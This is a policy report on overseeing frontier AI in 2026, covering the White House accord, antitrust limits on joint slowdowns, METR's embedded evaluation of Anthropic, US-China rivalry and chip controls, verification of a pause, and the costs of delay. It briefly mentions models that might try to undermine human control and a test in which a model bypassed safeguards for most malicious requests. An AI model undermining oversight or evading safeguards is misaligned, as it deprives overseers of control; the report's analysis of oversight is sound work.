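On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*,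 the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. Until that happens, it is only "morally binding", a phrase Austin quotes, so a company that breaks it faces embarrassment but no penalty.

The accord followed Trump's threat to use the government's criminal and regulatory powers against companies that tried to slow AI down (see section 6). But *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) quotes an official from another part of the White House who said that worried companies had "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models". A developer who heard both could not know whether the government would approve of a slowdown or prosecute the company for it.

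The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several of the signatories over the harm AI might do to consumers (see section 6), which adds to the uncertainty. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, attended the signing, and Austin reports that days later Trump appointed him to a new "Super Intelligence Force" that manages the government's relations with the same companies. There are good reasons to investigate harm to consumers, and an agency that can legally demand documents may learn things that an invited evaluator would not. But the administration wants to win the AI race, so companies could reasonably fear that its investigators will treat caution as an offense.

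The government also reviews frontier models under a voluntary framework that supports an executive order from June. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), AI policy advocates asked Trump to publish the framework. They objected to a confidential process that gives officials priority access to frontier systems, because the public can't judge a review without knowing its rules.

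### Antitrust law and joint slowdowns

Any company may slow down by itself, but a joint slowdown could break US antitrust law. If three developers agreed to delay their next models by 90 days, customers would wait longer and have less choice, as they would under a cartel. Good intentions might not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding by its members. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, but the Court held that the society could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

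Agreeing on how to test models carries much less legal risk, because companies in many industries set technical standards together. A harder case is an agreement not to release any model until it passes a shared test, because the test could delay releases by as much as the 90-day agreement would.

According to Austin, the companies had called antitrust law the biggest obstacle to coordinating on safety. The accord approves of regular meetings to set safety standards, and Austin likens this approval to "a soft antitrust waiver". It gives the companies little protection, because a president can't repeal a statute by signing an accord, and state attorneys general and private parties can bring their own antitrust cases. Austin also points out that the administration could approve the standards it likes and still prosecute companies for coordinating a slowdown.

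A narrow exemption from Congress would be more reliable, especially if a public agency had to approve and publish each agreement. Companies would then know what they could legally do, and the public would have some control over what they agreed to.

### The planned standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. According to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), the authority would turn the labs' earlier voluntary commitments into detailed standards. The planners were also discussing whether it should test models itself, as the Commerce Department's CAISI does now.

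The model for the new body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices American brokers. Demis Hassabis proposed an AI version in July, and the Trump administration was considering one that month, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The companies originally wanted federal oversight of the new body. Stan reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and the companies went ahead without it.

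Without federal oversight, the authority would lack the legal powers and outside check that make FINRA work. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA by law, so they can't escape its rules by resigning. FINRA can demand their records, fine them and expel them, and an expelled firm loses most of its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions, which stops FINRA from quietly rewriting the rules to suit brokers.

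The companies have not set out any enforcement powers for the AI authority. An expelled developer could keep training and selling models, and others may never join. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. The labs would also fund the authority. If its three founders paid equal shares, it would lose a third of its budget when one resigned. Members could pressure outsiders by refusing to do business with them, but a boycott might break antitrust law.

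The authority could still help by writing a good definition of an incident, which takes expertise rather than enforcement powers. If every developer used the same definition, outsiders could compare them. But politicians may treat the authority as a regulator and see no need for a real one.

### Who the embedded evaluators are

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), by October 15 the company had begun giving a team from METR the employee-like access Amodei had promised embedded evaluators. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to study the unpublished material and publish reasoned conclusions about the risks.

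METR takes no payment from frontier developers. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. It does accept free tokens, the units in which developers sell access to their models. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, partly because tokens are worth money. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a RAND program funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main backers are investors in Anthropic.

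Gyges worries more that the evaluators are too close to the people they evaluate. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Curi reports that a lead investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation ended.

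Ties like these would disqualify many accountants from auditing a company. But few people can interpret a frontier lab's training data, and most of them have worked at such a lab or know people who work at one. METR has also shown that it will criticize the companies that give it access. In May 2026 METR (2026) wrote of an Anthropic risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Among other problems, the report drew on a staff survey with too small a sample. Three months later Anthropic gave METR deeper access, which counts against Gyges's suspicion that evaluators must "play nice" or lose their place.

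Gyges is right about authority, though. Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, and METR can't halt a training run or block a release. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it provided "meaningful oversight or accountability".

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a company with thousands of employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, which over eleven weeks is about half a year's work for one person. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on training compute, staffing, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models.

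*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on records and what staff told it.

METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The best public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks, on which scores rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate.

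That estimate is quite uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of them fit the data about equally well. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) still finds the result significant but warns that it may not carry over to complex real-world work.

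METR's conclusion also rests on evidence that the public can't see. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, while METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether a finding depended on the missing material. METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this included an analysis of what might stop progress from speeding up further. Brinsa quotes METR's complaint that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

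Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That is a respectable reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would work against slowing the industry down. But Anthropic decides which information qualifies, and any company could use the same reason to hide something embarrassing. A reviewer who works for neither side could check the redacted material without publishing it.

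In August, Anthropic publicly said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the company was less certain in a confidential version of the report, where its central estimate was just below two but it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. Anthropic had not made this clear, but the public learned it despite the redactions. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

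Anthropic has set itself an early warning threshold for the automation of research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. The review appeared on November 5, almost four months later. METR could publish its disagreement, but it was still up to Anthropic to decide what to do.

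### How the overseers compare

The table compares the voluntary arrangements with two kinds of overseer that have legal powers.

| Overseer | Can it see? | Can it speak? | Can it compel? | Can the company dismiss it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff applying a voluntary framework | Yes, in most cases | Only with the company's approval | Only if executives agree | Yes |
| Outside auditors under the White House accord | What the company shows them | As far as their contract allows | No | Yes |
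| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as planned | Undecided | Undecided | No powers announced | Members could leave |
| METR at Anthropic | A great deal, but Anthropic can decline requests | Conclusions yes, much of the evidence no | No | Yes |
| FINRA | Yes, it can demand records | Yes, it publishes penalties | Yes | No |
| Federal bank supervisor | Yes | Very little | Yes | No |

Developers could improve METR's position without a new law. A contract could guarantee its access for, say, two years and let it publish a warning if Anthropic ended the arrangement early. Dismissing METR would then have consequences for the company, though METR still couldn't stop a dangerous experiment.

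### The companies' case for going first

The companies' best argument for voluntary steps is that they come sooner. If AI progress keeps speeding up, a weak evaluator this year could prevent more harm than a strong one in 2028. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on September 12, and the company announced 33 days later that METR's access had begun. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would not start until 18 months after it became law (see section 9).

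Amodei also argues that good practices spread through a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

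Competition has both encouraged and weakened voluntary frameworks. Rivals adopted their own after Anthropic published its policy, and competition later led Anthropic to weaken its policy.

Voluntary work can also build the expertise that regulators will need. METR found it useful to know the date on which most Anthropic employees could first use a model, because that date places unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Lawmakers could require every developer to report it. In September, after identifying six new incidents, OpenAI published a voluntary playbook for reporting incidents. A regulator could use it as a first draft.

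How much outsiders learn depends on what the companies let evaluators publish. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of auditing is premature, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, so nobody knows how to write a standard for auditors to check. Cotra argues that researchers can't develop such standards from judgments they can't examine. When Anthropic redacts METR's best evidence, METR's staff gain experience, but other researchers can't test METR's reasoning or improve on it.

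Voluntary steps may also make legislation seem less urgent. Curi reports that the White House favors letting the industry police itself. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told her that what the companies are doing is good but "only based on their goodwill". Amodei, however, wants Congress to make evaluators compulsory.

Congress could use METR's work before it creates a regulator. Mowshowitz suggests that it subpoena Anthropic for the full report. A committee could then read the redacted evidence in private, without Anthropic having to give it to its rivals.

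## Rivalry with China and international agreement

Congress could subpoena Anthropic, but it has no power over DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Z.ai, which build some of China's best models. Opponents of a slowdown often argue from this as follows:

1. China is close behind the United States in AI.
2. China would not slow down if American developers did.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse than the risks of developing AI quickly.
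4. So democratic countries must not restrain their own developers.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that any restraint would use up a significant part of the American lead. That is doubtful, because many of the rules in section 9, such as disclosure and incident reporting, would hardly delay a developer.

### How far behind China is

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. In May 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks and put it about eight months behind. In July CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to be about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December.

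Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on July 16, seemed to change this. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which produces what users see. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought it could narrow the gap within weeks.

Kimi K3 trailed the best American models in tests of hacking ability. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. Mowshowitz estimated in *On Kimi K3* that the model was at least four months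 behind overall and probably six.

The gap in hacking ability has broadly held since then. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's October model matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks. In July, the institute had estimated the gap between the best open-weight and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

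China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at around 3%, a record low. A percentage like this is hard to interpret. If one model scores 97 out of 100 and another 94, their scores differ by about 3%, but the weaker model fails twice as often.

China is therefore close behind, probably by four to eight months. A gap of that length is a larger difference in capability than it used to be, because models improve faster. At the rate METR measured (see section 4), a model six months behind can complete tasks only about a third as long as the leading model can. These comparisons leave out models that developers on either side have not released.

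### What chip controls do

The size of the gap depends partly on American export controls, which limit how many advanced chips Chinese developers can buy. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor in China's progress that the United States can control.

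Chinese companies have found ways around the controls. US prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips through Malaysia. Some developers rent American chips in Southeast Asia. Others train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. Anthropic says they collect these outputs through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

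The United States has begun to restrict Chinese companies' access to rented computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in effect since November 19, that requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

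Tighter controls may give American developers more room to slow down, but they may also make Beijing less willing to negotiate. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes the belief behind the controls, that the first country to reach something like human-level AI wins.

### Whether China would slow down

China regulates AI products more than their development. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require security assessments for publicly available services that could influence opinion, but exempt research that a company does not offer to the public. A national standards committee listed loss of control among the dangers of AI in its 2025 safety framework, which is voluntary. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. None of this commits China to slowing AI development, and its government does not appear to have publicly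 offered to do so.

Analysts at Fudan University wrote in June 2026 that no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities voluntarily. They do not speak for the Chinese government, but their view fits what both governments have done. In the fall, President Trump threatened American companies that tried to slow AI development (see section 6), so a Chinese official could equally argue that the United States would not slow down.

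Chinese developers' safety record gives some reason for concern. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a CAISI test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures show weak protection against misuse, but they do not show whether Beijing would agree to slow down.

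Kraus (2025) notes in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to a narrower measure than a slowdown, limiting AI's role in decisions about nuclear weapons. China probably would not slow down if the United States did so alone, but that is little evidence about whether it would join a verified agreement under which both slowed.

### The case for keeping a lead

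Anthropic probably makes the strongest case for staying ahead of China. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could remove that need. An army could also deploy a new AI capability within weeks. If a Chinese lab had been the first to build a model like Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks, the Communist Party could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone there had prepared.

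Anthropic also argues that a lead makes safety easier. When rivals are evenly matched, companies feel pressure to skip tests, and governments hesitate to regulate them. With a large lead, democracies would have time to set rules and more influence over China in safety talks. Anthropic thinks stricter chip controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

The company has a commercial interest in measures that hold back its Chinese competitors, but the danger it describes is real. It is harder to weigh that danger against the risks of speed. Suppose, for illustration, that racing lowers the chance of a Chinese lead by 20 percentage points and raises the chance of a global catastrophe by 5 points. Racing is worthwhile only if a Chinese lead would be more than a quarter as bad as the catastrophe. People who agree about the Chinese government can still disagree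 widely about the right figures.

Anthropic's argument also supports using some of the lead. If a lead is valuable because it gives developers time to be careful, they must take that time to benefit. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* makes a similar case for extending the American lead to allow more time to manage risks. Amodei likewise presents pacing as a way to gain time without giving up the American lead.

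### How long a 12-month lead lasts

Suppose the leader is 12 months ahead and its rival keeps advancing at full speed through its own research. If the leader moves at a fraction v of full speed, it loses 1 − v months of its lead every month. The rival catches up after 12 ÷ (1 − v) months.

| Leader's speed | Months until the rival catches up | Leader's progress by then, in months at full speed |
|---|---|---|
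| Stopped | 12 | 0 |
| 50% | 24 | 12 |
| 75% | 48 | 36 |
| 90% | 120 | 108 |

In every row, the leader gains 12 months of extra time, which it can take all at once or spread over years. In this simple model, the total delay cannot exceed the lead, so today's lead of perhaps six months would allow at most six months of delay. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day waits would fit comfortably within that. The legal waits Amodei prefers could total about a year or more (see section 9), which is too long for the United States to adopt alone under these assumptions.

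The leader can slow down or stop for longer if its rival progresses largely by copying. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that closes a fixed share of the gap each month by learning from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower slows down as it approaches because there is less left to copy. If copying accounts for 80% of the follower's initial progress, a leader with a 12-month lead can stop for about 24 months before the follower catches up. If the leader instead continues at half speed, the follower never catches up, although the lead shrinks towards 4.5 months' worth of progress.

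Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from copying. In Gan's main example, the leader is six months ahead and can stop for 12 months. Both figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, and given them, the model implies that copying supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Halving the rate of copying in that example gives the leader about three extra months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity gives the leader little more than one. Preventing distillation and theft could therefore give the leader more time for caution than restricting chips would, though Gan doesn't model the cost or difficulty of either.

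The timing of the leader's slowdown also matters. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. An American cap on monthly risk raises it to 97%, because the cap mostly slows the leader late in the race, when the less careful follower can catch up at the most dangerous stage. A 12-month American pause with continued safety research lowers it to 29%. That result assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, for instance by using its AI for defense.

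Some precautions do not reduce the American lead, such as Gan's option of taking compute for safety work from the share that serves customers (see section 5). Competition with China is a strong argument against a long American halt, but a weak one against better-isolated tests, outside audits or more safety research.

### How an agreement could be checked

A longer slowdown would need China to take part, and each side would need to know that the other was complying. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight treaty proposals and divides verification into tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and making sure that chips at known sites are not used for anything forbidden.

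| Method | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips at factories | New chips that never arrive at a declared site | Chips made before counting began |
| Satellite images | Unusual cooling equipment at large sites | Small or disguised sites |
| Electricity records | Large, constant power use | AI sites that look like cryptocurrency mines or factories |
| Reports of large training runs | False reports, if inspectors can rerun some of the work | Runs that nobody reports |
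| Inspectors, cameras and power meters | Forbidden work at known sites | Unknown sites |
| Whistleblowers and spies | Hidden sites, with luck | Sites with few staff |

Counting new chips is the most promising method because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Existing chips are harder to track. Epoch AI identified the owners of 15.7 million of the roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

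Satellites work well for detecting data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. Such sites need cooling systems that are unusually large for the size of the building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-meter container. Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that level.

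Because of these limits, a treaty that slows the largest developers is much easier to check than one that bans all training above a low threshold. If each chip sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could reach 10²⁵ operations in 29 days and 10²⁶ in under ten months. Its owner would still be far from the frontier, since OpenAI had the equivalent of about 170 times as many H100s at the end of 2025 (see section 1). But one of the eight proposals would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, which a single container of 100 chips could reach in under ten months.

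Better algorithms make this harder every year by reducing the compute needed for a dangerous model. Military secrecy is another obstacle. The analysts at Fudan University note that eight American technology companies agreed in May 2026 to put their AI on the Defense Department's classified networks, where foreign inspectors are unlikely to be welcome. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

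### Why the checks expire

Even a well-monitored pause on training stronger models can become harder to maintain, because the world keeps building data centers. If compute doubles every six months, a country that secretly resumes training after a year has four times as much compute as it had when the pause began, so its rival has less time to notice and respond.

In Gan's example, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a paused leader if the follower cheated at the start, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year and 5.7 months if it cheated after two. The visible gap between the countries' models stays the same throughout.

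Gan then asks when both countries would still pay for enough monitoring. In the example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1, and cheating without getting caught is worth 3.2. A country caught cheating in time ends up in the race and gets 1. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32%, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

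Reaching 32% takes many more resources when inspectors have six months to find the cheat than when they have a year. Before counting the burden of monitoring, the agreement is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing. That burden starts at 0.86 per country and would rise to 1.80 by month 24. It equals the agreement's benefit at month 18.9, after which the countries would rather race than bear it.

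| Change to Gan's example | Agreement lasts until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| Restarting development takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | Month 25.5 |

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than specific dates, such as the treaty's failure in month 19. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause by the United States and China. A pause that long would need either much cheaper monitoring than in Gan's example or a limit on building new data centers as well as on training.

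A closer race would make an agreement more urgent but harder to maintain. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and at the baseline cost of monitoring, the agreement could not start. This somewhat supports Anthropic's view that talks go better when one side is well ahead. But a weaker country may gain less from signing. If the leader could expect 55% of the control in an open race instead of half, Gan's agreement would last only until month 10.8.

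### Which institutions could do this

AI has no inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and PauseAI and others want one. The IAEA's inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the agency can report violations to the UN Security Council.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a limited model for an AI agreement between the United States and China because it was designed mainly to restrain other countries. As recognized nuclear powers, both open only the nuclear sites they choose to IAEA inspection, and either can veto action by the UN Security Council. A closer precedent is the series of arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, under which each side inspected the other's weapons and could respond if it found cheating.

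Countries could also build frontier models together in a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory founded in 1954. CERN pools money and scientists for experiments that no member could easily afford alone, and it has no authority over other laboratories. Members of an AI version could see what the laboratory was doing, but it would slow the race only if they also limited their own developers. Otherwise it would be one more competitor. A laboratory limited to safety research seems easier to agree on, and shared safety research extends the agreement in Gan's example by more than six months. No joint laboratory of this kind links the United States and China.

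The United Nations General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarize research on AI's risks and benefits, excluding military uses. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together to discuss policy. Neither body can inspect a data center or order anyone to stop developing AI. The United States, which has the most advanced models, voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, and this will limit the panel's influence there.

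National AI institutes have more technical skill. Britain and the United States published joint tests of Kimi K3 a week after its release. But Kraus writes that when the American institute became CAISI in 2025, Washington changed its mission to include guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. That mission could conflict with helping to enforce a treaty, if CAISI had to do so.

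The United States and China have a bilateral dialogue on AI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends using it to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. This work could begin before either government agreed to slow AI development.

Two governments could not run the whole system alone, because counting chips also requires Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands to cooperate. Taiwan would be the most delicate case, since China claims it and the UN does not recognize it as a member. The IAEA has inspected Taiwan's nuclear sites for decades despite this, which offers a precedent.

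## Costs of delay and the danger of state power

Even if China agreed to slow down, there would be reasons not to. Delay could lead to deaths, and a pause could end in a sudden jump in capability. Some researchers think the danger is exaggerated, and others fear what a government would do with control over AI.

### What a year of delay costs

Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Amodei mentions this in the same essay where he calls for pacing. He expects that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If he is right, slowing AI down will mean that some people die who would otherwise have lived.

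About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If advanced AI prevented half of these deaths as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would lead to 31 million more deaths. But the delay would save lives if it reduced the chance that AI kills all eight billion people. The two effects are equal when a year of extra safety work lowers that chance by about 0.4 percentage points. The table shows what share of the risk the extra year must remove for the delay to save lives overall.

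| Chance of extinction without delay | If AI would prevent half of all deaths | If AI would prevent 5% of all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% of the risk | 0.4% of the risk |
| 1% | 39% of the risk | 4% of the risk |
| 0.3% | Impossible | 13% of the risk |

Someone who puts the risk at 10% should therefore accept a year's delay even if it helps safety only slightly, but someone who puts it at 0.3% and expects extraordinary medical advances should reject any delay.

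For the first few years, the right-hand column is probably more realistic. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that clinical trials limit medical progress more than drug discovery does, though they want to make trials faster. If they are right, a year's delay in AI capability may delay cures by much less than a year. Researchers could also keep looking for drugs with existing models under pacing.

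Delay also postpones economic gains. A delay that cost the world a hypothetical $6 trillion in lost output would cost $750 per person. Many people in rich countries would pay that to lower their own risk of death by 0.4 percentage points, but hundreds of millions elsewhere could not afford to.

### Bostrom's case for a short wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. On these assumptions, launching it immediately raises life expectancy unless the chance of extinction is above 97%, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years is worth about 40 years on average.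 If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

These limits come from comparing a launch now with no launch ever. Bostrom also gives a formula for the best delay in years:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the chance of extinction from an immediate launch. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ (1/40) and m₁ (1/1,400). If safety work cuts the remaining risk by a fraction g each year, r is −ln(1 − g). A negative answer means that waiting doesn't help. The formula gives these delays:

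| Chance of extinction now | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

The longest delays make sense when the risk is high and safety work reduces it at a moderate rate. Waiting is pointless if safety work achieves almost nothing, and a long wait is unnecessary if it reduces the risk very quickly.

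These delays are too short because they assume a death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% of people each year. The actual rate is about 0.8%, or 62 million deaths among eight billion people. Bostrom's figure gives the right average lifespan but puts far too many deaths in the first few years, since most people alive today are not yet old. With 0.8% in the formula, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls 10% a year rises from 8 months to about 11 years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because today's population will die faster as it ages, but the correction clearly favors more caution.

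The model also leaves out everyone who might be born later, and extinction would prevent all of their lives. Häggström calls the paper accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom is more careful than that label suggests. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says other important factors would affect which timing is best overall.

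Bostrom adds that delay would harm some people more than others. Those who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. This is uncomfortable for supporters of delay, because the people who decide whether to delay will mostly be healthy and well-off.

His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have a system capable enough to matter, then pause for months or perhaps a few years before deploying it fully. He reasons that safety researchers learn most from studying the actual system. This is closer to Amodei's proposed waits between models than to PauseAI's ban. The break-ins of 2026 are a problem for this advice because they happened during testing, which means that systems need precautions even before they are deployed.

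Even people who mainly want AI's benefits soon may have a reason to support pacing. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) sums this up as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The reason is that a serious accident could lead governments to impose a much longer halt than anyone now proposes.

### The jump when a pause ends

Bostrom also warns that chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause. When the pause ended, developers would use all those improvements at once, and capability might jump without giving people time to get used to intermediate models. OpenAI's catch-up in pretraining in early 2026 may be a small example (see section 4).

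If the compute available to developers kept growing fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending has, the first model after a two-year pause could use 16 times as much compute as the last model before the pause. The jump would be smaller if developers bought fewer chips because they had no new models to train. They would still need many chips to serve customers, though, and could switch those to training after the pause. Researchers could also keep testing ideas on small models, unless the pause covered that too.

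Pacing reduces the problem but does not remove it. If a law let the compute used for training double each year while the supply of chips quadrupled, after two years developers would be using a quarter of the compute available to them. Lifting the limit would then allow a fourfold jump, compared with a 16-fold jump after a full pause. Regulators could shrink the jump further by raising the limit in steps, with a safety review at each. Limits on building data centers would slow the accumulation of chips directly, but they would also affect hospitals and banks unconnected to frontier models, and would do little to slow improvements in algorithms.

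A pause can be useful even if developers later make up most of the lost time. If they recovered nine months of a 12-month pause, dangerous models would still be delayed by three months, and safety researchers would have had a full year to study existing models. However, everyone else would have to adapt to a year's worth of change in a much shorter time. The catch-up objection is therefore strong against a pause that ends abruptly, but it mostly supports deciding before a pause begins how it will end.

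### AI as a normal technology

All of these calculations assume that AI might cause a catastrophe. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, disputes the view behind that fear, which treats AI as something like a separate, superintelligent species. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society.

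Much of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* is about speed. Narayanan's slides for a talk of the same name separate inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organizations to adopt them. A model can improve in a few months, while a hospital may need years to change how its staff work. If adoption is that slow, society would have more time to respond than the models' test scores suggest.

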